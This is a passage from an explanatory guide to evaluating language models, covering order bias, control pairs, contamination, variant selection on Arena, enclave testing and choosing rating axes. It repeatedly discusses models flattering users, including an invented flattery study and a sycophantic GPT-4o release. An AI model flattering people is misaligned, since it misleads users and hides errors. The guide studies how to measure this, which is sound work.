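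Order bias has two standard remedies. A team can choose the order at random for each pair, which spreads the bias evenly between the arms on average. Or it can show every pair in both orders and average the verdicts, which balances the positions exactly but doubles the work. Repeating only part of the study takes less work. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) randomly labelled the three answers in each case A, B and C, then had 26.7% of the cases judged again with the labels in a different order.

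Repeating pairs in the opposite order also shows how many verdicts depend on the order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent of four model raters and in 53% for the least consistent. Averaging over both orders keeps the order from favouring either arm, but many of these raters' votes then cancel out and provide no information about quality.

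### A rater that failed its control

Najafgholizadeh (2026), in *Train the Sampler You Run*, had an extreme case of this. The paper is about diffusion language models, which start with blanked-out text and fill in several words at each step. Using fewer steps is faster but makes the writing worse. Najafgholizadeh fine-tuned a small public model to lose less quality, then asked model raters to compare whole passages in three contrasts:

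| Contrast | Text being tested | Compared with | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| c0 | Original model, 8 steps | Original model, 16 steps | How much does halving the steps cost? |
| c1 | Fine-tuned model, 8 steps | Original model, 16 steps | Does fine-tuning make up for that cost? |
| c3 | Fine-tuned model, 16 steps | Original model, 16 steps | Is the fine-tuned model better at equal speed? |

Each contrast had its own control pairs. Both texts in a control pair came from the same model with the same number of steps, but one used a setting that makes word choice more random and the writing worse, so a competent rater should prefer the other. For c3, Najafgholizadeh had to build the control pairs from the original model, because the fine-tuned model's more random text was too close in quality to its normal text to test raters.

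Raters saw every pair in both orders. A win scored 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0. A rater's results counted only if the 95% confidence interval for its score on the control pairs was entirely above 0.60.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.503 on the control because it chose the second text 99.2% of the time, whatever the texts were. Each pair was shown in both orders, so nearly every pair ended as one win and one loss, which averages to 0.5.

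Qwen's scores in c1 were also almost exactly 0.50. Najafgholizadeh's rule was to call the fine-tuned model "noninferior" if the whole interval lay above 0.45, and Qwen's votes would have met it easily. Because each pair was shown in both orders, those votes looked like evidence that the two models were equally good, and only the control pairs showed that Qwen was ignoring the texts.

ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet passed. In their combined votes, the original model with 8 steps won just 6.4% of comparisons against itself with 16 (c0), while the fine-tuned model with 8 steps won 44.8% against the same opponent (c1). The c1 figure alone looks like a narrow defeat. With c0 beside it, one can calculate how much of the lost quality fine-tuning recovered, counting 50% as full recovery:

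$$\frac{0.448 - 0.064}{0.5 - 0.064} = 0.88$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 0.97. In c3, Claude preferred the fine-tuned model 79% of the time and ChatGPT 76%.

### Differences that nobody meant to test

The c3 preference for the fine-tuned model was 88% at first, but that comparison handicapped the original model. The original had never learned to produce the first token (a small unit of text) in a passage, because the software that normally runs it supplies that token. Najafgholizadeh's software made every model produce its own. When both models were rerun with the token supplied, the preference fell to the 76% and 79% above. The main finding held, but about ten points of the 88% had come from this setting, which was unrelated to the fine-tuning method.

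Arms should use the same prompts, randomness setting and maximum answer length, and differ only in the feature under test. An identical length limit can still be unfair to wordier systems. In Anand's study, about 15% of the answers hit the limit and stopped mid-answer, which hurt those systems more.

Answer length is the most common confound. In Anand's data, it accounted for 13–17% of the differences between systems on public benchmarks. When prompts specified a format and length, longer answers lost their scoring advantage. Such instructions are an easy fix when length isn't part of what is being compared, but they make the test less like ordinary use.

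Suppose the fine-tuned assistant in the flattery study writes answers half as long as before, which leaves less room for praise. The team could add an arm in which the unchanged assistant is told to be brief. If that arm also scored 22, there would be little reason to pay for fine-tuning. Adjusting the results statistically for length is riskier. If fine-tuning works by deleting a gushing first paragraph, the answers are shorter because the fine-tuning worked, and the adjustment would remove part of the effect the team wants to measure.

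### Testing the differences

A simplified version of Anand's model shows why it helps to compare the arms prompt by prompt when the same raters judge them all. Let the score that rater *r* gives arm *a* on prompt *i* be

$$X_{air} = \mu + \alpha_a + \beta_i + \gamma_r + \varepsilon_{air}$$

where μ is the overall average, α is the effect of the arm, β is the effect of the prompt, γ is the rater's harshness, and ε is everything else, including a rater's particular dislike of one arm. Subtracting arm B's score from arm A's gives

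$$X_{Air} - X_{Bir} = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\varepsilon_{Air} - \varepsilon_{Bir})$$

The prompt and the rater's general harshness have cancelled out, so there is less noise to hide the difference between the arms.

With the new system prompt, 18 test prompts stopped drawing flattery and 6 started to. If the new prompt made no difference, those 24 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would happen by chance about 2.3% of the time (p = 0.023). This paired test meets the usual threshold of 0.05, but an ordinary test that treats the same answers as two unrelated samples, with flattery in 40 out of 100 and 28 out of 100, gives p = 0.073.

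Every extra arm also adds comparisons that could produce a false positive. Three arms make three pairs, and five make ten. If nothing differs and the team runs ten independent tests at 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Pairs that share an arm aren't independent, so the true figure for five arms is somewhat lower, but still far above 5%.

Holm's correction brings the chance of any false positive back down to 5%. The team sorts its p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, and divides by one fewer each time. It stops at the first failure. Suppose that fine-tuning stopped flattery on 24 prompts and started it on 6, and that the two remedies differed on 24 prompts, split 15 to 9:

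| Comparison | p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged and fine-tuning | 0.0014 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 | Significant |
| Unchanged and new prompt | 0.023 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 | Significant |
| New prompt and fine-tuning | 0.31 | 0.05 / 1 = 0.05 | Not significant |

The team can conclude that both remedies reduce flattery. A set of 100 prompts may be too small to detect a real difference of six points, so the team can't conclude that fine-tuning reduces flattery more than the prompt does or that the two are equally good.

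The new prompt only just passes, and whether it does depends on how many comparisons the team counts. If the team had added the null arm and the lavish-praise arm and tested all ten pairs, the threshold for the new prompt would have been at most 0.0167, and it would have failed. It makes more sense to treat the control arms as checks the study must pass and correct only for the three comparisons that matter. But the team has to settle this in its written plan, before it opens the key.

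Preregistration means recording such a plan, with a date, before the results exist. The flattery team's plan should state the comparisons, the majority rule, how the team will treat missing votes, and what score each control arm must reach. Najafgholizadeh fixed the rules for each contrast before any rater saw its texts, and logged the expected result of each experiment. One set of Claude's ratings turned out to rest on instructions that hadn't been saved word for word. Before seeing any new ratings, Najafgholizadeh decided to replace that set, and then published both. The new ratings were slightly less favourable to the fine-tuned model.

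Xu and Chen committed their plans with timestamps and logged every departure from them. They did not record one set of file fingerprints before starting their fourth study, so they presented all of that study's results as descriptive rather than as hypothesis tests.

Neither a plan nor a repeat run can fix a faulty procedure. Xu and Chen's project began with an earlier result, on a smaller model, that had held up on a second batch of questions. They later compared the scores with trivial baselines and checked what the model had received, and discovered that the software had been sending it the correct answer to each question as part of the conversation. The second batch had gone through the same software, so it had the same fault.

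## What does held-out test material protect against?

A second batch of questions did not expose the fault in Xu and Chen's software, because held-out material only guards against reporting a score that new prompts would not reproduce. Such a score can arise because the model trained on the test items, the team adjusted its prompts or rubric to suit them, or the team tried many versions and reported the one that scored best by chance.

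### Models that have seen the test

Contamination means that test items have got into a model's training data. It is often accidental, since developers train models on enormous amounts of web text and many test sets are on the web.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect of contamination by training small models from scratch on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of a test set of 5,000 maths problems. Up to about ten copies barely raised accuracy, while around 100 copies raised it to the maximum. Rewording the problems or changing the numbers removed the gain, so the models had memorised text rather than learned maths.

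On that evidence, rewording a leaked question would make it a fair test again, but these models had at most 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) got a different result with a 7-billion-parameter model in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. After they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half. Even when only 4 in 10,000 training items were reworded test items, the rate they estimated for real training data, accuracy on unseen puzzles rose by 10 to 11 points.

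The gain mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks, which suggests that the models had learned patterns specific to one test. This evidence is weak for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored close to guessing on the related benchmark to begin with. The two studies also differ in training data as well as model size. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned on worked solutions by a stronger model, which may have taught a method that copies without worked solutions, mixed into a large amount of web text, do not.

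Filters won't solve this, because developers usually look for long runs of identical text, and even the best single filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed only 6.5% of the reworded pairs they had found. They report at least one such match in Olmo 3's training data for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and every problem in MBPP, both sets of programming problems. It is doubtful that these figures are lower bounds, as they claim, because a model judged about 100 candidates per problem from each training dataset. A judge that wrongly flagged just 3% of unrelated items would find at least one false match among 100 for 95% of problems. A stronger model rechecked the matches, which should have removed some of the errors. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out that using recent material doesn't guarantee a clean test either, but that inflated scores don't always change the order of a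 leaderboard.

Training on material similar to the test can raise scores even on open-ended tasks, such as tests for flattery, that have no answer key to memorise. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* with data from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. They fine-tuned the same model three times, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. On 500 prompts taken from Arena, these versions beat the same rival 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. The versions trained on Arena data scored slightly lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

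Arena objected that the experiment could not show how its visitors would vote, because a model had picked the winners on a fixed set of prompts. This is a fair objection to the paper's claims about the leaderboard, but it matters less here because the experiment still shows a large gain on the kind of prompt used in training and no gain elsewhere.

In the invented flattery study, all three arms start from the same model, so test prompts in its original training data should affect the arms about equally. Test prompts that appear in the fine-tuning examples are a bigger concern, because only one arm is trained on those examples.

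### Keeping near-copies on one side

The flattery team chose its 100 test prompts at random from 130. That works if the prompts are unrelated, but suppose 26 people wrote five each. A random split would put prompts from about 19 of those people in both the tuning and test sets. Someone who submits five business plans probably writes them in much the same way, so the engineers could tune the system prompt to one person's plans and then test it on that person's other plans.

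The remedy is to split the prompts by writer, so that all the prompts from 20 writers go into the test and all those from the other six go to the engineers. For InstructGPT, an early model trained on human ratings, OpenAI assigned prompts to training or test according to the user who submitted them, and removed prompts that shared a long opening passage (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*).

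Different people can also submit the same prompt. In almost 200,000 Arena conversations, Singh and colleagues found that removing duplicates and near-duplicates within each month shrank the data by a fifth on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Splitting by date or by user would leave copies on both sides of the split, so a team has to search for near-copies as well and put each cluster entirely on one side.

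Prompts from one source, such as a textbook chapter or a template, belong on the same side of the split for the same reason. Splitting by topic goes further and tests whether a remedy carries over to a new kind of request. For example, the engineers might see only poems while the test has only business plans. That is a harder test than most products need, and a poor result wouldn't mean that the remedy fails on poems.

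In the MuSR result, training on one half of the collection still helped with the other, even though the two halves shared no puzzles. This suggests that no split within one collection is completely safe. A few dozen prompts from an unrelated source would be a useful check.

### Adjusting the system or the rubric

A team can spoil a test without training on it. Suppose the engineers read the assistant's test answers, notice that it keeps calling poems "luminous", and forbid the word in the system prompt. The flattery count falls, but the assistant may call new poems "radiant" instead.

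Held-out test material also protects the rubric, which is easier to overlook. The flattery team decided during its pilot that stock openers such as "great question" would not count as flattery. If it had decided this after reading the test answers, it might have known that the fine-tuned assistant used such openers more than the others did, and the rule would have lowered that assistant's flattery count. This could have happened without anyone intending it. Because it is reasonable either to count these openers or to exclude them, the team has to choose between the two rules using spare prompts.

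### Picking the best of many tries

Even a team that never reads a test item can get a misleading score from it. Suppose a company builds ten variants of a model, all equally good, with a true score of 1,200. Each variant's test score has a standard error of 8 points, so luck typically moves it up or down by about that much. If the company reports only the highest score, that score will on average be

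$$\mu + m_N\sigma = 1200 + 1.54 \times 8 \approx 1212$$

where μ is the true score, σ is the standard error, and $m_N$ is the average highest value among *N* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten draws it is 1.54. The reported score is about 12 points too high, although no variant is better than any other and every individual test was fair.

| Equally good variants tested | $m_N$ | Average excess in the best score |
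|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 9.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12.3 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 18.0 points |

Most of the excess comes from the first few tries. Collecting four times as much data would roughly halve the standard error, and therefore the excess.

The same thing could happen in the flattery study. If the engineers tried ten useless system prompts on the 100 test items and the counts of flattering answers varied independently around 40, the lowest count would be 32 or 33. That drop of 7 or 8 is more than half of the 12-answer drop, from 40 to 28, reported for the new system prompt.

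In practice, variants usually differ somewhat in their true scores, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 8, the best of ten will score about 17 points above the average variant, and about half of that lead will remain on a fresh test.

For the same reason, a test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. A team that runs its test after every change and keeps the version that scores best is also picking from many tries, only more slowly, and each round makes the score a worse guide to performance on new prompts. The usual defence is to make all such choices on development prompts and use the test set only once. With only 30 spare prompts, the flattery team's choices will be noisy and it may well pick a mediocre system prompt, but the test will still give an unbiased score for that prompt. If the team then wants another round of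 changes, it needs new test prompts.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Arena's visitors supply new prompts every day, so its test set should stay useful longer than a fixed one. Selection can still distort its leaderboard, which rates models using visitors' votes. Singh and colleagues examined 2 million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested several anonymous variants at once and published a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 variants on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March, and academic labs had none.

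Singh and colleagues simulated how much this helped, but their paper gives inconsistent figures: in one passage, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another, about 50 points from testing twenty. By the formula above, those gains would require scores with standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points.

They also ran a live test by submitting two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them worked. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

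Arena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but selecting the highest of several noisy scores can inflate the result even when the models are identical. Arena's criticism of the simulation is stronger. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the assumed spread of scores had determined the result, and that the simulation had mixed real differences between variants with luck. It also argued that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help companies find their best model. In Arena's own simulation, based on real votes, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and this gain shrank as new votes came in.

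An 11-point gain from 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5 points, so 27 equally good variants would gain about 10. The identical copies had wider intervals, with standard errors of roughly 11 points, which would raise the gain from 27 variants to about 21. Luck therefore probably accounts for 10 to 20 points at most in a case like Meta's, which is far short of 100 but enough to pass several competitors. Nobody outside the companies and Arena can say how much any company gained, because the private scores are unpublished.

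Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but they don't correct for a model that suits Arena's voters better than it suits other users. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which Arena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human preferences, and that Meta should have made this clearer. More votes from the same visitors would only have confirmed that it appealed to them. Willison also criticised Arena's first response to the paper for not addressing the main complaint, that companies could enter dozens of models and publish only the best.

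Arena has since changed part of its procedure. It had been counting votes cast before a model's release towards the model's first published score. In its reply, it promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, but only for companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which contains the rules in force in October 2026, applies this policy to any model tested anonymously before release. The model's score stays "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes, but the rules no longer specify how many.

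Companies may still test multiple variants, with no fixed limit, and Arena still reports the results to them privately. It also gives them conversation data from those tests to help them improve their models. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to cap the number of variants, suggesting three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. The new rules deal fairly well with lucky scores, but outsiders still can't see how many attempts came before a published score.

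### Raters who supplied no training data

A team can hold out people as well as prompts. Suppose five employees write the plainer answers used to fine-tune the assistant in the flattery study's third arm, and then rate all the arms. The fine-tuned assistant has learned their idea of plain speaking, so they may like it more than other raters would, even if every test prompt is new.

About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs to train InstructGPT. To check whether its answers appealed only to those contractors, Ouyang and colleagues asked others, who had produced no training data, to compare them with answers from GPT-3, the model InstructGPT was built from. The new contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original ones did.

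In a related check, the team divided its contractors into five groups, trained a model to predict the preferences of four, and tested it on the fifth. The model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by people in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by people in the held-out group. The small drop suggests that InstructGPT had not just learned the quirks of particular contractors. But the new contractors came from the same suppliers as the old ones, so the check provides little evidence about people with different backgrounds or needs.

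More recent studies have tested parts of the same question. In Kirk and colleagues' *PRISM-X*, participants judged models that had been fine-tuned on the participants' own earlier ratings, so they were not held-out raters, and their liking for those models may not extend to other people. The schoolteachers in Vennemeyer and colleagues' study of praise were closer to held-out raters, but they judged whether praise was excessive rather than which of several trained models was better.

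### A test that the developer could not read

Holding out prompts is harder when the evaluator and the developer are different organisations. An outside evaluator normally sends its prompts to the developer's servers and must trust the developer not to keep them. Alternatively, the developer could give the evaluator the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but companies guard these closely.

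In August 2026 Google DeepMind and four partners announced a pilot that avoided both. *Double Blind Evals*, the joint technical report (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), describes two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, ran one with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software that coordinated the evaluations.

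Both evaluations took place in a secure enclave, a computer whose processor encrypts everything in memory with keys that the machine's operator can't read. The processor produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which each side can check before sending anything. Google DeepMind then sent the weights, the evaluator sent the prompts, and the model answered inside the enclave. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

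Code was a harder problem than data. Google did not want to reveal all the code that runs Gemini, but hidden code could in principle copy the prompts and send them out. The design therefore lets hidden sections use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. In practice, Gemini relied on too many of Google's private functions for the team to replace them all, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect.

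Outsiders also can't rebuild the exact operating system that ran in the enclave to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the report that contained the fingerprint. The standard argument for enclaves is that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to break into one. That is less reassuring here because the cloud company was Google, whose own model was being tested.

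The pilot therefore shows that two organisations can run a real evaluation with much stronger protection than a contract offers. It does not prove that Google could not have read the prompts, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

Secrecy also doesn't ensure that a test is good. MLCommons warns that experts wrote the AILuminate prompts to be clear and easy to assess, so they are not real users' requests, and that a good result doesn't mean a model is safe. Secrecy makes flaws like these harder for outsiders to find. Nor can it keep similar material out of training. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* provides public practice prompts alongside the hidden ones, and the MuSR experiment suggests that training on such prompts could raise a score even if the hidden ones never leak.

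An enclave also does not prevent selection. A developer that learned its score after each run could submit 27 variants and publish the best without reading any of the prompts. The software lets the two sides agree in advance who receives the results, but this helps only if they also limit the number of runs.

None of this can be checked against the pilot's findings, which aren't public. AVERI graded its own run and gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The technical report doesn't give a safety score, the number of prompts, or the number of people who graded each answer.

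"Double-blind" also has a different meaning here than in medicine. A double-blind drug trial usually hides who got which treatment from the patients and from the people treating or assessing them. In the pilot, neither side could see the other's property. AVERI's staff knew they were grading Gemini, so if they expected it to be especially safe or unsafe, that expectation could have affected their grades despite the enclave. A future study could provide both kinds of blinding by running several models in an enclave and giving graders the answers under random codes.

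## How are the qualities to be rated chosen, and how is their coverage recorded?

Blinding and fresh prompts make ratings fairer, but raters only report on the qualities a team asks about. The simplest question is which of two answers is better. Suppose one answer bluntly and correctly tells a user that their code has a bug, while the other praises the code and misses the bug. A rater who values correctness will pick the first and a rater who values kindness may pick the second, and both have followed their instructions. With a panel of five, the verdict depends on which kind of rater the team recruited, and nobody can tell from the votes what the winner was better at.

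Rating accuracy and flattery separately solves this problem, but the team then has to decide which qualities to rate. Of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read, 98% named the qualities being rated, but only about half gave any reason for choosing them. The qualities usually come from a written specification of how the model should behave, a theory or list of possible harms, or what users say matters to them.

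### Axes from a specification

When a developer publishes rules for its models, a team can turn each rule into an axis. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) split OpenAI's Model Spec into 46 statements, Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude into 49, and the rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from DeepMind, into 23. For each statement, GPT-4.1 proposed scenarios, wrote prompts, answered them and scored its own answers from 1 to 5. The team kept 20 prompts per statement, with scores spread across the range, for a total of 2,360. Sixteen models from six developers then answered them, and model raters gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each answer followed the statement.

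When a developer's own model both answered the prompts and judged the answers, Anthropic's followed its document 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. These figures aren't a fair ranking of the companies, because the documents contain different requirements, Google's model had to follow rules written for another chatbot, and the prompts came from a search based on GPT-4.1's answers. Because of that search, the figures also don't show how often models break their rules in ordinary use.

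The results for single statements are more informative. One statement in OpenAI's document is that refusals should be about one sentence long and should not preach. Claude models followed the document well overall but did badly on this statement because many of their refusals were long and included commentary that could seem judgmental.

Most models also scored badly on a statement about preventing imminent harm. It requires a model to try to prevent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. In one case, all the model raters failed three answers because they explained how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues blame the statement's wording, since CPR instructions could well prevent the harm. A team that takes an axis from a specification therefore still needs to pilot it.

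A specification also contains only what its developer chose to write down, and none of the three documents covered every area that Ahmed and colleagues found across them. Going through a specification line by line can still expose gaps in testing. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy, but the company didn't test for it before releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Axes from a theory of harm

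A team can also start from an account of what could go wrong. AILuminate, the safety benchmark in the secure-enclave pilot, sorts its prompts by hazard, such as violent crime or self-harm. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) breaks one disputed idea into parts. OpenAI looked for recurring patterns in its models' answers to political questions and defined five axes:

- User invalidation: dismissing the user's view in political terms, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
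- User escalation: echoing and amplifying the user's political stance.
- Personal political expression: presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for just one.
- Political refusal: declining a political question without a valid reason.

The test has about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models. Bias usually appeared as personal opinions, asymmetric coverage or escalation, while invalidation and refusals were rare. Charged prompts produced the most bias, with charged liberal prompts producing more than charged conservative ones. With a single bias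 score, the engineers could have seen that there was a problem, but not that they should work on stated opinions before refusals.

None of the five axes measures factual accuracy. An answer with an invented crime figure would be rated as biased only if it also, for example, covered one side or amplified the user's stance, so a low bias score doesn't mean that a model's political answers are true. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but it attributes this partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions, so the share among political conversations would be more useful.

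### Axes from what users notice

HUMAINE is the largest attempt to build axes from users' own ratings. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) developed it at Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, and describe it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They began with a pilot of 514 people whose mix of age, sex, ethnicity and politics matched that of the US population. Each person did six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals, with a different model for each, and rated the models on 30 scales, including accuracy, tone, transparency and cultural awareness.

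Thirty questions are too many to ask after every conversation, so Petrova and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together. If people who find a model accurate nearly always find it useful too, one question may be enough to cover both qualities. The team expected five groups, but when they fitted that structure to the data, the estimated correlation between "task effectiveness" and "reasoning" was 1.006. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so this was a sign that the two couldn't be separated using the ratings. An analysis with four groups was more stable than those with three or five.

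The four final axes are task performance and reasoning; communication style; interaction fluidity and adaptiveness; and trust, ethics and safety. Choosing them took some judgment, since the paper describes task effectiveness, reasoning and adaptiveness as one closely related group but puts adaptiveness on a different axis from the other two.

In the main study, 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. Petrova and colleagues recruited them from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country. Each participant chose a topic and talked to two anonymous models for at least three turns, sending every message to both. They then picked the better model, or declared a tie, on each of the four axes and overall.

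Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Other models' ranks varied by axis. Grok 3 ranked second on task performance but eighth on both communication style and fluidity, while Magistral Medium ranked second on fluidity and twelfth on trust. The paper ranks Gemini first on every axis in one passage but ranks DeepSeek V3 first on communication style in another.

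The axes also differed in how well they separated the models. Ties made up 10% of the overall votes, 17–20% of votes on communication style (depending on the age group), 32–39% on task performance, and 65% on trust, ethics and safety. The models may have become about equally safe, or the conversations may have given people little to judge. The second explanation is probably at least part of it, because participants chose their own topics and 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information. A conversation about football, for example, rarely gives a model an opportunity to behave unsafely. HUMAINE's roughly 24,000 votes on trust are therefore fairly weak evidence about safety, and Petrova and colleagues recommend scenarios designed to elicit unsafe behaviour.

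The trust results are also easy to misread. VentureBeat reported that in a later round Gemini 3 Pro had a "trust score" of 69%, up from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score is how often the model ranked first on trust across demographic groups, not the share of people who trusted it. If ties were still common, the model could have ranked first with only a small lead among the people who chose a side.

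Age divided participants more than ethnicity or politics. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Among people aged 18 to 34, Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK, but among those aged 55 and over it ranked fifth and tenth. Some of this variation must be chance, since each group supplied only about 130 to 190 comparisons per model on average. But the groups were similar in size, so chance doesn't easily explain why age had nearly twice the effect of politics.

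Asking users also misses some qualities. None of the 30 pilot scales was about flattery, and people who enjoy being flattered are unlikely to complain about it. A team that relies on users to choose the qualities should therefore check its list against a specification or a list of harms.

### What an average hides

A team with several axes may want to combine them into one score. Suppose the raters in the flattery study had also judged all 300 answers for accuracy and courtesy. The table shows how many answers out of 100 passed on each axis.

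| Axis | Unchanged | New prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free of flattery | 60 | 72 | 78 |
| Accurate | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Courteous | 90 | 84 | 87 |
| Average | 80 | 82 | 82 |

The two remedies have the same average score, which is higher than the unchanged assistant's. But fine-tuning nearly doubled the number of inaccurate answers, from 10 to 19, and the average doesn't show this because the drop in flattery offsets it. The ranking also depends on the weights. If accuracy counted double, the new prompt would score 84, the unchanged assistant 82.5 and the fine-tuned assistant 81.75, so fine-tuning would fall from joint first to last.

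An unweighted average gives every axis equal weight. In SpecEval's overall scores, the statement about short refusals counts as much as the one about imminent harm. A team that needs a single number should choose the weights before seeing the results and also publish the separate scores. For some axes, a minimum score makes more sense than a weight, because courtesy doesn't make up for dangerous advice.

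### When one impression spreads

Separate axes only help if raters judge each one independently. Under the halo effect, one strong impression of an answer affects the ratings of its other qualities. A rater put off by a gushing answer might mark it down for accuracy without checking the facts. If the fine-tuned assistant then scored better on accuracy only because it flattered less, the team would be counting the same improvement twice.

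Correlated ratings don't prove a halo effect, because the qualities themselves may be related. *AGORA* (2026) gives the example of an incoherent summary, which is often less relevant as well. The 30 scales in HUMAINE's pilot may have collapsed into four because the qualities are related, or because people formed one overall impression and repeated it across the scales. Factor analysis alone can't show which explanation is right.

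In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a human rater gave second-language writing an overall mark and separate marks for several aspects. The overall mark correlated more strongly with the reference scores for logic (0.762) than the rater's own logic mark did (0.723). Two other aspects showed the same pattern. The paper suggests that a halo effect or real links between the aspects could explain this.

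*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried to separate the two by measuring the halo that remained after a statistical adjustment for writing quality. On one set of essays, this remaining halo was 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters, compared with a median of 0.19 for model raters. On another, it was 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters, compared with a median of 0.37 for model raters. Model raters may therefore be less prone to halo than people, but this is weak evidence, because the human figures fell to between 0.00 and 0.26 when the researchers analysed the same people without the models. The researchers conclude that halo figures from differently calibrated studies aren't comparable, and they apply this criticism to their own preregistered comparison too.

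A good rubric can reduce the problem. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support conversations, gives raters short descriptions and contrasting examples for each axis, and asks them to mark an axis only when one answer is clearly better on it. The flattery team could also have its raters judge every answer for flattery before anyone rates accuracy, or use different raters for each axis. To check whether this worked, the team could add control items, including gushing answers that are correct and plain ones that are wrong. If raters mark the correct gushing answers as inaccurate, flattery is affecting their accuracy ratings.

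### Recording what the study covered

In the early 2020s, developers tested their models on such different sets of tasks that some prominent models had no test in common. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) made the gaps visible by listing what they wanted to measure before deciding what was feasible. Their benchmark, HELM, crossed 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising news, with seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They measured 98 of the 112 resulting combinations. Before HELM, models had been tested on an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios. Liang and colleagues raised this to 96.0% by running 30 models under the same conditions.

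The extra columns revealed problems that accuracy scores alone would not have shown. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the third most accurate model scored 72.6%, but 38.9% in the robustness test, which makes small changes to the input, such as typos. The choice of columns can also change which model ranks first. Petrova and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the favourite in their study, ranked 13th on HELM.

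A study that uses raters needs more detail in each cell, because a filled cell might contain five votes on each of 100 answers or one vote on each of three. Suppose the flattery team adds other axes but can't collect five votes on everything. Its 100 test prompts are 40 poems, 35 business plans and 25 pieces of code, and each has an answer from all three arms. The table gives the number of items, the votes per item, and raw agreement, which here is the share of rater pairs that gave identical votes.

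| Axis | Poems | Business plans | Code | Users in distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 120 items, 5 votes, 76% | 105 items, 5 votes, 81% | 75 items, 5 votes, 88% | Empty |
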